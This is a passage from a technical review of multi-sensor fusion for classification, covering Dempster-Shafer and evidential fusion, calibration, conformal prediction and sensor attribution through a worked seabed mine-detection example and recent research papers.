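For each possible answer, the operator saw how much evidence supported it, how much contradicted it and how much was uncommitted, so she could distinguish an answer with little evidence from one with plenty on both sides. An explanation facility coloured the link from the most influential report red, and a text window named the most and least influential reports. The facility ranked reports by a logarithmic measure of information. Like decibans, this measure adds up across sources, but it shows only how much a report contributes, not whether it supports or contradicts an answer. In Mansell's illustration, the most influential report came from an eyewitness, and an operator who doubted the witness could discount or remove the report and repeat the fusion.

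Mansell tested Horizon on a limited set of synthetic data, where it fused up to 20 reports in nearly real time. A worst case with 35 reports took 2.3 minutes on a computer of the time. He mentions praise for the interface but reports no experiment with operators, so this work does not establish whether the three-part display or the red link improved classification.

### Trusted multi-view classification

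Horizon's users typed in many of the masses by hand. Since about 2021, researchers have trained neural networks to produce them. Zongbo Han and colleagues called their version trusted multi-view classification, where a "view" is the data from one sensor or one way of describing an object. The method works in four steps.

1. Each sensor has its own network, which outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e for each class. An ordinary classification network must make its outputs add up to 100%, so it has no way to express a complete lack of evidence.
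2. With K classes, the total S is the sum of all the evidence plus K. The belief mass of class k is b = e/S, and the uncommitted mass is u = K/S. Researchers usually call u the uncertainty.
3. Dempster's rule fuses the sensors. Because the masses are now all on single classes or uncommitted, it simplifies to

 fused b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (1 − C) for each class

 fused u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

4. The probability of a class is its belief mass plus its share of u. Most applications share u equally among the classes, which would be a poor choice on a seabed where 5% of objects are mines.

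Suppose the sonar network outputs 8 units of evidence for "mine" and none for "harmless". Then S = 10, the belief in a mine is 0.8, and u is 0.2. Splitting u equally between the two classes gives a mine probability of 0.9. A broken camera that contributes no evidence has a probability of 0.5, but its u of 1 at least shows that the 50% reflects ignorance.

### Why contradiction lowers the reported uncertainty

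If the camera works and its network outputs 8 units for "harmless", the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the fused uncertainty u is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.11. The probability of a mine drops to 50%, as it should, but u is lower than either sensor's 0.2 even though the two sensors contradict each other.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Uncommitted mass conflicts with nothing, so C can never exceed the mass that the first sensor has committed, 1 − u₁. More exactly, writing Σb₁b₂ for the sum over classes of the two sensors' beliefs multiplied together,

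1 − C = u₁ + u₂(1 − u₁) + Σb₁b₂ ≥ u₁

Dividing u₁u₂ by a number at least as large as u₁ gives at most u₂, and swapping the sensors gives at most u₁. The fused u therefore never exceeds the smaller input, and equals it only if one sensor has no evidence or the smaller input is zero. The same argument applies each time another sensor joins, so u never rises, however much the sensors disagree.

The low value of u is correct in one sense, because u measures missing evidence and the two sensors have supplied a lot of evidence. The fused result, 0.44 for each class and 0.11 uncommitted, is the same as a single sensor with 8 units of evidence for each class would give. But the single sensor may have observed an ambiguous object, whereas one of the two disagreeing sensors may be broken. The fused output doesn't distinguish between these cases.

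The drop in u becomes a problem when someone treats u as an overall measure of doubt. Doan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Dempster's rule in *ProMUSE*, a program for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and write that high conflict between sources increases uncertainty. That is true only in comparison with sources that agree. If both sensors in the example had favoured a mine, u would have been 0.04. Their disagreement gives a higher u of 0.11, but this is still lower than the u of either sensor before fusion.

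The difference matters in this program because u determines which tests a patient gets. The program starts with cheap clinical data, adds an MRI scan if u is above a threshold, and adds an expensive PET scan if the fused u is above a second threshold. A patient whose clinical data and MRI contradict each other, as in the example, has a fused u of 0.11 and a 50% probability of disease. A patient whose two results agree, each with u = 0.33, also has a fused u of 0.11, but a 94% probability of disease. Because u is the same for both, no threshold on u would give the first patient a PET scan without also giving one to the second. Doan and colleagues choose the thresholds that give the best accuracy, and report using 50 to 90% fewer scans with competitive accuracy, so the problem may be rare in their data. A threshold on C or on the probability would avoid it.

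*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) makes the more careful claim that conflict makes the fused probability diffuse. In its example, fusing 90% and 10% with 10% and 90% yields 50% each. The claim is correct for two directly opposed sensors, but Zadeh's example shows that it doesn't hold in general. The paper also caps each sensor's evidence at 1,000 units, which guarantees some uncommitted mass and prevents division by zero but doesn't entirely remove Zadeh's oddity. If the sonar has 900 units for mine and 100 for scrap, and the camera has 900 for rock and 100 for scrap, the fused belief in scrap is 0.66.

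Usama and Jung's more useful step is to keep the conflict measure, C, as a separate output. During training they penalise the network when it is wrong and C is low, so that it learns to output a high C when it makes mistakes. They report that a person who reviewed the 20% of cases flagged this way would catch 80% of the errors.

### Making conflict count

Bezirganyan and colleagues try to correct u itself. Their method, discounted belief fusion, first measures the conflict between each pair of sensors by multiplying the distance between their probabilities by (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂), so that only confident sensors can conflict strongly. It then uses Shafer's formula to discount each sensor according to its conflicts with all the others, and averages the results. In the example, the distance is 0.8 and the conflict is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. Each sensor's reliability falls to 0.49, and u rises to 0.61.

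| Rule | Fused u if the sensors agree | Fused u if they contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Yager | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Averaging the evidence | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Discounted belief fusion | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The middle column shows the familiar cost of averaging, which is that agreement between sensors adds nothing. Averaging in pairs also depends on the order of the sensors. Evidence of 3, 5 and 10 units gives 7 in one order and 5.25 in the reverse, which is why Bezirganyan and colleagues average all the sensors at once. (Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification*, blame Dempster's rule for sensitivity to order, but it gives the same result in any order.)

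With three or more sensors, discounted belief fusion gives the least weight to the sensor that disagrees most with the others. This is sensible if faults are rare and independent. But scrap metal can cause the sonar and the magnetometer to make the same error, and then the camera would lose the most weight even though it was correct.

Bezirganyan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets by replacing one view of each test object with a view from a different class. They then checked whether u was higher for these altered objects than for normal ones, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

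| Dataset | Dempster | Discounted belief fusion |
|---|---|---|
| CalTech | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| HandWritten | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PIE | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| CUB | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Scene15 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The method had little effect on the last two datasets because at least one view there was already very uncertain, so there was little conflict to discount. Classification accuracy hardly changed on any dataset. In several of these benchmarks, the "views" are different sets of features computed from one picture, and replacing a view with a random one is a cruder fault than most real sensors develop. For both reasons, the perfect score on CalTech is no reason to expect the same at sea.

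Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, drop Dempster's rule and work with fuzzy memberships, which are scores from 0 to 1 that needn't add up to 1. A class's credibility is high when its own membership is high and every rival's is low:

credibility = ½ (own membership + 1 − highest rival membership)

Their uncertainty is the average entropy of these credibilities, scaled to equal 1 when every credibility is 0.5. Memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 give an uncertainty of 0.47. Fusing them with 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.5 and 0.5, which raises the uncertainty to 1, so contradiction now increases uncertainty, as a supervisor would expect. However, two memberships of zero also give an uncertainty of 1, so this figure alone again fails to distinguish conflict from lack of evidence. The method also computes a conflict score for each view, which a display could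 show beside the uncertainty.

The training data may contain contradictions too, and a network will eventually memorise them. Duan and colleagues train the network once and record how badly it fits each view of each example. They use this record to identify the views that probably don't belong, then train again from scratch with less weight on those views. When 60% of the examples in both training and testing contained conflicting views, the method was the most accurate on all eight datasets. On handwritten digits, it reached 92.3%, against 89.1% for its predecessor. With no conflict, it was slightly worse than its predecessor on some datasets.

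Another test measured how well uncertainty separates clean from conflicting examples. With the threshold set to sort 95% of one kind correctly, a recent evidence-based method got 87 to 94% of the other kind wrong on four datasets. The fuzzy method got 9% wrong on a fashion dataset but 57% wrong on aerial photographs of land use.

### Whether one sensor's uncertainty is comparable with another's

All the evidence-based rules above assume that an uncertainty (u) of 0.2 from the sonar network means the same as 0.2 from the camera network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, argue that it often doesn't. Training rewards each network for putting more evidence on the right class than on the others, but it doesn't put the networks' evidence on a shared scale. If a network outputs 80 units of evidence for a mine instead of 8, it still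 favors the same class, but its u drops from 0.2 to 0.02 and it will dominate the fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the number of layers in one network changed its uncertainty for identical input. On the Caltech images, views with the same stated uncertainty also differed in how often they were right.

Their fix, unified routing, uses a separate network, the router, to set the weights instead of the individual networks. For each object, the router processes the data from all the views together and assigns each view a weight. The system then takes a weighted average of the evidence, including evidence from one extra network that uses all the views.

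Across eight datasets, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 18.2 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the best earlier method. Calibrating each view's uncertainty separately before fusion worked less well. An 18-point gap is still large, and on two datasets the gap was 44 and 53 points even though the system classified nearly every object correctly. Its stated confidence on those two must have been far too low, and supervisors could learn to ignore it.

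Routing also does not solve the problem of contradiction. If one sensor gives 8 units of evidence for "mine" and another gives 8 for "harmless", their equally weighted average has u = 0.2, the same as each sensor alone. The router would have to give less weight to whichever sensor is wrong about the current object, and it seems to do this only weakly. Its average weight for each network correlated well with that network's overall accuracy (0.78), but for individual objects the correlation between a network's weight and whether it was right was only 0.18. A supervisor who saw a high weight on the sonar would learn that the sonar is usually accurate, but very little about whether it is right about the current object.

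## Whether the fused probability matches how often the classifier is right

The 18-point gap that Zhang and colleagues measured is a failure of calibration, meaning that their system's stated confidence didn't match how often it was right. Engineers can check calibration only on a large batch of objects, because a single object either is a mine or isn't, and both outcomes are consistent with a probability of 72%.

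### A reliability table

Suppose divers inspect 1,000 objects that the classifier has scored, and find 50 mines. Grouping the objects by their fused probability gives a reliability table.

| Fused probability of a mine | Objects | Average stated probability | Mines found | Share that were mines | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 800 | 3% | 8 | 1% | 2 |
| 20 to 40% | 80 | 30% | 8 | 10% | 20 |
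| 40 to 60% | 50 | 50% | 10 | 20% | 30 |
| 60 to 80% | 40 | 70% | 12 | 30% | 40 |
| 80 to 100% | 30 | 90% | 12 | 40% | 50 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of objects in each group:

ECE = (800 × 2 + 80 × 20 + 50 × 30 + 40 × 40 + 30 × 50) / 1,000 = 7.8 points

The 800 objects that are almost certainly harmless dominate this average and make it look tolerable. For the other 200, which will take up most of the supervisor's time, the average gap is 31 points. The gaps are also imprecise when a group is small. With 12 mines among 30 objects, chance alone could move the share of mines by about 18 points in either direction.

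A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful either. A classifier that gave every object a 5% probability of being a mine would have an ECE of zero here, but its probabilities would not distinguish mines from rocks.

The object in the original ledger, with its fused probability of 72%, belongs in the fourth row, where only 30% of the objects were mines. As in the scrap-metal example, the ledger shows the calculation accurately but doesn't show that the result is wrong. It may even make the error harder to notice, because strong entries for the sonar and the magnetometer look like good reasons for a high probability.

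### A changed base rate

Mines are rare, so engineers may train a classifier on equal numbers of mines and harmless objects to give it enough mines to learn from. Suppose its 90% is perfectly calibrated on such a mixture. Odds of 9 to 1, starting from even prior odds, mean that the readings have a likelihood ratio of 9. Where 5% of objects are mines, the same readings give odds of 1/19 × 9 = 9/19, which is a probability of 0.32. In general,

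new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the ledger, this correction is one extra entry of −12.8 decibans, the same for every object. The classifier would have to output 99.4% for the corrected probability to reach 90%.

The correction is exact only if the proportion of mines is all that has changed. If the new waters also contain more scrap metal, the "harmless" class contains a different mixture of objects, so the likelihood ratios change too.

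### Missing sensors and bad weather

A classifier that loses a sensor has less information, so it should be less confident on average. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) reports that classifiers with several kinds of input usually become more confident when one input is removed. It proposes penalising the classifier during training whenever removing an input raises its confidence. This penalty may discourage some correct behaviour, because confidence should sometimes rise for an individual object. In the original ledger, for example, the camera counted against a mine, so losing it correctly raises the probability of a mine from 72% to 83%.

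Bad conditions can be worse than a missing sensor, because the classifier still receives data and may not treat it as poor. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in fog and murky water. In fog, every model's accuracy had fallen to its floor at a visibility of 1.95 metres. Three of the models still had an average internal confidence of 68 to 81%, with an ECE of 44 to 56 points. The confidence they stated in words averaged 90 to 100%. Another model's internal confidence fell with its accuracy, but it was underconfident in clear conditions, averaging 70% confidence when it was right 86% of the time. The models received only camera images, so they had no second sensor to check the images against.

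*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) measures calibration in classifiers that fuse optical satellite images with radar images to label each pixel with a type of land cover. Clouds obscure the optical images but not the radar images. The expected calibration error (ECE) here compares the probability the classifier assigns to its most probable class with how often that class is right.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, cloudy | ECE, clear (points) | ECE, cloudy (points) |
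|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDC, the paper's own | 71.1% | 65.0% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| CloudSeg | 69.0% | 63.4% | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| FTransUNet | 66.5% | 60.6% | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| CMX | 65.3% | 61.1% | 4.20 | 4.19 |

Accuracy, averaged over the land-cover classes, fell by four to six points under cloud, but calibration did not get worse. This is probably because the training images included clouds, so the classifiers could learn how much to lower their confidence. The paper correctly describes CloudSeg and FTransUNet as overconfident under cloud, but their calibration errors were no larger there than in clear areas.

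EDC's ECE over all pixels was 0.46 points, lower than in either the clear or the cloudy areas alone. This can happen only if errors in opposite directions cancelled when the two areas were pooled. Overall ECE may therefore be low even when there are errors in both conditions, so a supervisor who works mostly in bad weather needs a reliability table for bad weather.

Research on fusion for driving often measures detection performance rather than calibration. *RAF* (2026) found that adding a camera to existing lidar and radar systems brought little improvement in bad weather and sometimes made detection worse. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) deliberately corrupts camera or lidar data and records how well the system still detects objects. Such scores can't establish whether a system is well calibrated, since the satellite results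 show that a classifier can lose accuracy and remain well calibrated.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests calibration directly, using camera and lidar detectors and ten kinds of sensor corruption at three levels of severity. It tunes its corrections on normal driving data and measures how far a detector's internal features depart from their normal range. This departure could indicate unfamiliar conditions, which a fixed correction does not account for.

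### What recalibration does to the ledger

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a classifier that is too confident. Engineers divide the log-odds by a temperature T, chosen so that the probabilities fit labelled cases held out from training. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. With more than two classes, they divide each class's log score by the same T, which doesn't change the most probable class or the accuracy. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues (2017), among others, with showing that modern networks are often miscalibrated and that this method helps.

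The log-odds are the sum of the ledger's entries, so dividing them by T divides every entry by T. The entries keep their signs and order, and the explanation remains exact. The middle column below shows this for T = 2.

| Entry, in decibans | Original | Everything divided by 2 | Only the sensors divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −12.8 | −6.4 | −12.8 |
| Sonar | +10.8 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Magnetometer | +9.0 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
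| Camera | −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | +4.0 | +2.0 | −4.4 |
| Probability of a mine | 72% | 61% | 27% |

However, temperature scaling also halves the prior to −6.4 decibans, which corresponds to waters where 19% of objects are mines instead of 5%. If the classifier is overconfident because it overcounts the sensors' evidence, engineers should scale only that evidence, which lowers the probability to 27%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of mines and harmless objects avoids this problem because its prior entry is zero. Engineers can scale its output before correcting for the base rate. With T = 2, scaling lowers an output of 90% to 75%, and the correction then lowers it to 14%. Correcting first would give 41%.

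Temperature scaling can't correct the miscalibration shown in the reliability table above. It leaves 50% unchanged, although only 20% of the objects in that row were mines, and a temperature above 1 would raise the low probabilities, which are already too high. Subtracting 6 decibans from every total would work better. It lowers 50% to 20% and 30% to about 10%, matching the observed rates, but it lowers 90% only to 69%, still well above the observed 40%.

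A non-linear correction can match every row. Isotonic regression, for example, uses a step function that never decreases to replace the stated probabilities with observed frequencies. If the five groups are the steps, 72% becomes 30%, or −3.7 decibans. But multiplying every entry by the same factor cannot turn a total of +4.0 into −3.7 without reversing every sign, which would make the sonar image count as evidence against a mine. Engineers could instead add a line labelled "recalibration, −7.7" to restore the sum. This line would not correspond to any sensor, and its value would change with the total, since an object at 50% would need −6.0.

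Better calibrated confidence also doesn't restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression improved the calibration of detectors on foggy street images, but the fog still made them worse at locating objects. Temperature scaling sometimes achieves little, as in *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026), where it hardly changed the error on a task that requires probability judgements from several kinds of input.

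Calibration might improve if the correction depended on which sensors are working. *Missing Modality-Aware Calibration for Trustworthy Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) does this for brain scans. It uses a small network to set a separate temperature for each point, based on which types of scan are available and how hard that point is to classify.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the supervisor a set of labels, such as {mine} or {mine, harmless}, instead of correcting the probability. It comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true label, a frequency called coverage. Engineers could get 90% coverage as follows.

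1. They take 99 objects whose true class they know and which the classifier did not train on.
2. For each, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. They put the scores in order and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new object, they keep every class whose score would be no higher than the threshold, which here means every class with a probability of at least 35%.

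An object with a 72% probability of being a mine gets the set {mine}. One with a 44% probability gets {mine, harmless}.

This works because, if the new object comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the true class. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, but a poor classifier will produce large sets.

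The guarantee holds on average across objects, not for each individual object. Suppose there are 950 harmless objects and 50 mines, and the sets contain the true label for 890 of the harmless objects and 10 of the mines. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the sets omit "mine" for 40 of the 50 mines.

Engineers can guard against this by computing one threshold from mines alone and another from harmless objects alone. Each class then has its own guarantee, which still holds if the base rate changes, because the method compares mines only with other mines. This requires more data. Azizi (2026), in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, notes that a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases in each group. Where 5% of objects are mines, engineers would have to inspect about 380 objects to find 19 mines.

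### Conformal prediction when inputs are missing

If engineers set the threshold with all sensors working and one then fails, the new objects no longer resemble the calibration objects, and the guarantee no longer holds. Azizi measured this effect in systems that use tables, text and images to predict a number, such as the rent of a Swiss apartment. These systems output an interval rather than a set of labels, and the target coverage was 95%.

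On IMDB-WIKI, a collection of face photographs with accompanying data, blanking out the text and images reduced coverage, the share of prediction intervals that contain the true value, to 75.8%. Recalibrating on cases with the same inputs blanked restored coverage to 95.3% but made the intervals 125% wider. Blanking out only the text changed almost nothing, so the effect of a missing input depends on how much the system relied on it.

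Azizi also measured coverage for the cases where predictions from the separate inputs differed most. Coverage was 92.3% with a single threshold for all cases and 94.8% when these cases had their own threshold. A system can also use the conflict measures described earlier to widen its interval when its sensors contradict each other.

In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) applied conformal prediction to classification with the evidence-based networks described earlier. An extra network uses all the inputs together. A missing input contributes no evidence, so Dempster's rule ignores it. During training, the system randomly removes inputs so that it learns to work without them. The system then sets a separate threshold for each possible combination of available inputs, so three inputs require seven thresholds.

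The score that determines the label sets is

score of a class = 1 − probability of the class + λ × fused uncertainty u

where λ is a constant that engineers tune. This has an odd consequence. For a given object, the last term adds the same amount to every class's score, so if λ is positive, a higher u makes it harder for any class to enter the set. By itself, the term makes the sets smaller when evidence is scarce. The guarantee still holds on average, but a supervisor would expect the opposite.

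Moayedikia compared the separate thresholds with a single threshold on three tasks: recognising digits from images and speech, rating sentiment in videos, and detecting humour in talks. The target coverage was 90%.

| Task and method | Coverage, all inputs | Coverage, some missing | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, single threshold | 89% | 67% | 1.79 of 10 |
| Digits, separate thresholds | 89% | 89% | 5.65 of 10 |
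| Sentiment, single threshold | 88% | 94% | 4.55 of 7 |
| Sentiment, separate thresholds | 89% | 90% | 4.72 of 7 |
| Humour, single threshold | 90% | 95% | 1.83 of 2 |
| Humour, separate thresholds | 91% | 90% | 1.72 of 2 |

With separate thresholds, coverage also stayed close to the target for individual combinations. The lowest coverage on the three tasks was 87.7%, for humour detection from sound alone.

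The digit comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The single threshold covered only 74% of all test cases, but a threshold set on the same mixture of complete and incomplete inputs should have covered about 90%, so Moayedikia seems to have set it on cases with both inputs present. The result shows the damage an unplanned sensor loss can do, but not that separate thresholds are much better than a single threshold set on realistic data.

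The set sizes show that a supervisor can learn little from a coverage guarantee. The humour task has two classes, like the seabed example. If no set was empty, an average size of 1.72 means that 72% of the sets contained both labels. Such sets are always correct but don't help a supervisor choose between the labels. If overall coverage was 90%, the sets with one label were right only about 65% of the time. A supervisor who saw {mine} from such a system and assumed it was 90% reliable would greatly overestimate its reliability.

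Separate thresholds also become impractical with many sensors. Moayedikia estimates that each combination of sensors needs about 100 labelled cases for a stable threshold. The Uber car in Tempe had 20 lidar, radar and camera units, which allows more than a million combinations. Moayedikia suggests pooling similar combinations, which weakens the guarantee, but has not tested this.

The method also requires a correct record of which inputs are missing. A camera clouded by silt still counts as present, so the system would use the threshold for clear pictures. More generally, Moayedikia cites a bound by Barber and colleagues on how far coverage can fall when conditions change. The largest possible loss is the total-variation distance between the old and new cases, which is roughly the share of cases that would have to be replaced to turn one population into the other. Moving from waters where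 half the objects are mines to waters where 5% are gives a distance of 0.45, so a single threshold set for 90% coverage is guaranteed to give only 45%.

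## Tracing a neural network's probability back to its sensors

If a classifier adds up weights of evidence from each sensor, a supervisor who suspects a sonar fault can see how much the sonar contributed to the result. A neural network that mixes the sensors' features has no separate contributions to read, so engineers have to estimate them. Their methods often disagree, partly because the methods measure different things.

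### Why the entries disappear

A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results to a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose that one unit in the seabed classifier computes

output = max(0, sonar signal + magnetometer signal − 4)

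For the current object, the sonar signal is 2 and the magnetometer signal is 3, so the output is 1. If either signal were zero, the output would be zero. The unit therefore detects a combination of signals, which engineers hope to achieve by fusing features instead of decisions. But it isn't obvious how much of the 1 came from the sonar, and a real network feeds the outputs of many such units into further units.

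### Removing a sensor

The most direct method is to switch a sensor off and see how far the probability falls. Here we set aside the camera and assume the network has learned to give the same probabilities as the original ledger.

| Sensors working | Probability of a mine |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Sonar alone | 0.39 |
| Magnetometer alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.83 |

Removing the sonar lowers the probability by 54 points, and removing the magnetometer lowers it by 45 (both calculated before rounding). These drops total 99 points, but the two sensors together raised the probability by only 78. Part of that rise occurs only when both sensors are present, so removing each sensor separately counts that part twice.

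The supervisor with the suspect sonar wants to know what the probability would be without it, which is 30%, so she doesn't need the figures to add up.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's total gain among its members so that the shares add up to the total. Engineers treat each sensor as a member of the group and average what it adds to the network's probability over every order in which the sensors could be added.

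| Order of arrival | Sonar adds | Magnetometer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar first | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Magnetometer first | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.44 | 0.35 |

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula. For p sensors,

share of sensor j = sum over groups S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [value of S with j added − value of S]

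where S runs over every possible group of the other sensors, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of sensors in it. With two sensors, every weight is ½. The number of groups doubles with each extra sensor, so three sensors need 8 runs of the network and ten need 1,024.

The "value" in the formula is the probability for one object here, but according to the same paper, research on several kinds of input typically uses predictive performance instead. The shares then describe how useful each sensor is on average. A sonar could account for the largest share of accuracy and still add nothing to the classifier's probability for the current object.

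Even for one object, the sensors' shares depend on whether engineers divide the probability or the log-odds. In log-odds, the sonar adds 10.8 decibans and the magnetometer 9.0 in either order, so the Shapley values equal the weights of evidence and stay the same wherever the object lies. The shares of probability also depend on how common mines are in the area. Where one object in 1,000 is a mine, the same two readings raise the probability to only 9%, with 4.5 points from the sonar and 4.1 from the magnetometer. A supervisor there would conclude that the sensors mattered almost equally, whereas with the 5% prior the sonar's share was a quarter larger than the magnetometer's.

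On either scale, the average can hide how much a sensor's contribution depends on the order in which the sensors are added. In the scrap-metal example, the magnetometer added 4.0 decibans after the sonar and 9.0 before it. Its Shapley value is the average, 6.5 decibans, an amount it adds in neither order.

### What "absent" means

Engineers can leave a sensor out of a ledger by deleting its line, but a trained network still needs a number in every input. They therefore have to choose a value to represent "absent", and that choice can change the answer a great deal.

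Suppose the magnetometer has only two readings, "metal" and "no metal", and engineers represent the sensor's absence by zero, which is also the network's input for "no metal". In the engineers' tests, 200 of the 1,000 mines and 900 of the 1,000 harmless objects gave a "no metal" reading, so that reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 and counts strongly against a mine.

| What replaces the magnetometer's "metal" reading | Probability of a mine | Fall from 0.83, in points |
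|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the line deleted from the ledger) | 0.39 | 45 |
| Zero, meaning "no metal" | 0.12 | 71 |
| Readings from randomly chosen objects, results averaged | 0.22 | 62 |
| Readings from objects with a similar sonar image, results averaged | 0.39 | 45 |

SHAP, a widely used method for computing Shapley values for machine-learning models, works like the third row. It draws the replacements from one overall reference set and assumes that the inputs are independent, as *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. The two sensors in the example are independent among mines and among harmless objects, but not across all objects, because both respond to mines. Only 13.5% of all objects give a "metal" reading, compared with 37% of those with this sonar image. Drawing the replacements from similar objects, called conditional sampling, accounts for this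 dependence and recovers the exact answer.

Engineers might try to avoid the choice by training a second network without the magnetometer, but comparing the two networks can mislead. Suppose a network with a camera and a radar finds a vehicle that a camera-only network misses. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, call it a clear error to credit the radar, because the two networks learned from different inputs and may use the camera differently. The same caution applies to *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, which runs a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and sorts objects by which detector found them. It separates the results by distance, which is sensible because lidar returns thin out with distance while image detail fades at a different rate. The comparison shows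 where each detector fails, but it doesn't show how a fused network weights the two sensors.

### Redundant sensors

Suppose the ship carries two identical sonars that always produce the same image, and the network counts their shared evidence once. Removing either sonar doesn't change the network's probability, because the other still supplies the image. Measuring contributions by removing one sensor at a time therefore assigns each sonar zero, although together they contribute 10.8 decibans. Shapley values assign each sonar 5.4 decibans.

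Now suppose the network ignores the second sonar. With random replacements, the second sonar's share is zero, but with conditional sampling it is again 5.4 decibans. This is because engineers who "remove" the first sonar under conditional sampling draw its replacements from objects with the same image on the second, which restores the information they removed. Conditional sampling measures how much evidence the readings provide, while random replacement comes closer to measuring what the network uses. A supervisor who saw 5.4 decibans for each sonar might wrongly assume that this network could rely on the second if the first failed.

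### Saliency maps for a camera and a radio

Gradient methods measure the slope of the output with respect to each input, which is how much the output would change per unit of a very small change in that input. In the unit above, the slope is 1 for both signals. Engineers can compute the slope for every pixel of an image in one backward pass through the network and display the results as a heat map, called a saliency map. Because a slope describes the effect of a small change, it doesn't show what would happen if a sensor were lost. Slopes for different sensors are also hard to compare, because one might be per unit of pixel brightness and another per unit of magnetic field.

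Researchers at Oakland University in Michigan and the US Air Force met a further difficulty when they used a camera and radio receivers to identify vehicles (Vakil, Blasch and colleagues, *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data*). The receivers are passive, so they pick up radio signals without sending any. In the recordings, several vehicles drive in and out of a garage, and similar ones swap places where the camera can't see them. The researchers first made saliency maps for each sensor separately. The camera's maps roughly matched the moving vehicles, but the radio's maps were blank because a network with only the radio data was more or less guessing.

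They therefore laid a chart of the radio data over each camera image and trained one network on the combined picture. They sorted the maps by hand by whether they highlighted the camera's content, the radio chart or both. Most maps highlighted the camera's content while the target was in view. Maps that highlighted both often appeared when the target was hidden but a similar vehicle was visible.

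This pattern is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the network works. Vakil and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is subjective. The network had trained on the same frames, and where the chart lay over a vehicle, a bright pixel could belong to either sensor. The overlay also made the network less accurate, so the maps explain a network that nobody would choose for its accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of targets found and is 1 at best, never exceeded 0.9, whereas the group's best network scored 1.0.

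In *Finding Explanations in AI Fusion of Electro-Optical/Passive Radio-Frequency Data*, Vakil, Blasch and colleagues (2023) returned to the more accurate design and estimated the weight of four inputs: the camera images, the radio charts, and two sets of features, one computed from each sensor's data to correlate as strongly as possible with the other's. The camera images had the highest average weight, followed by the radio's correlated features, and the plain radio charts had the lowest.

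The weights come from a simpler model that imitates the network. Both models scored perfectly, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The correlated features also make it hard to attribute a result to one sensor, because engineers chose them to capture what the sensors have in common. A high weight on the radio's version does not show that the radio added anything the camera lacked. The best evidence that it did is that, for the vehicle least often in the camera's view, the radio's correlated features weighed as much as the camera images.

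A third design classifies each sensor's data separately and then combines the decisions. In *Explainable Hybrid Decision Level Fusion for Heterogenous EO and Passive RF Fusion*, Vakil, Blasch and colleagues processed the camera data in two ways and the radio data in three, trained a classifier on each version, and combined the five decisions with a decision tree, whose rules a person can read. They also scored each input's importance by generating counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case, and summarising the results.

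| Input | F1 score by itself | Importance in single cases | Importance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, optical flow | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Camera, thresholding | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Radio, Wigner–Ville distribution | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Radio, wavelet transform | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Radio, histogram | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The importance scores rank the inputs in the same order as their individual accuracy, so they add little to what engineers would have guessed. Their sum also has no meaning, so the two camera scores can't be combined into one score for the camera.

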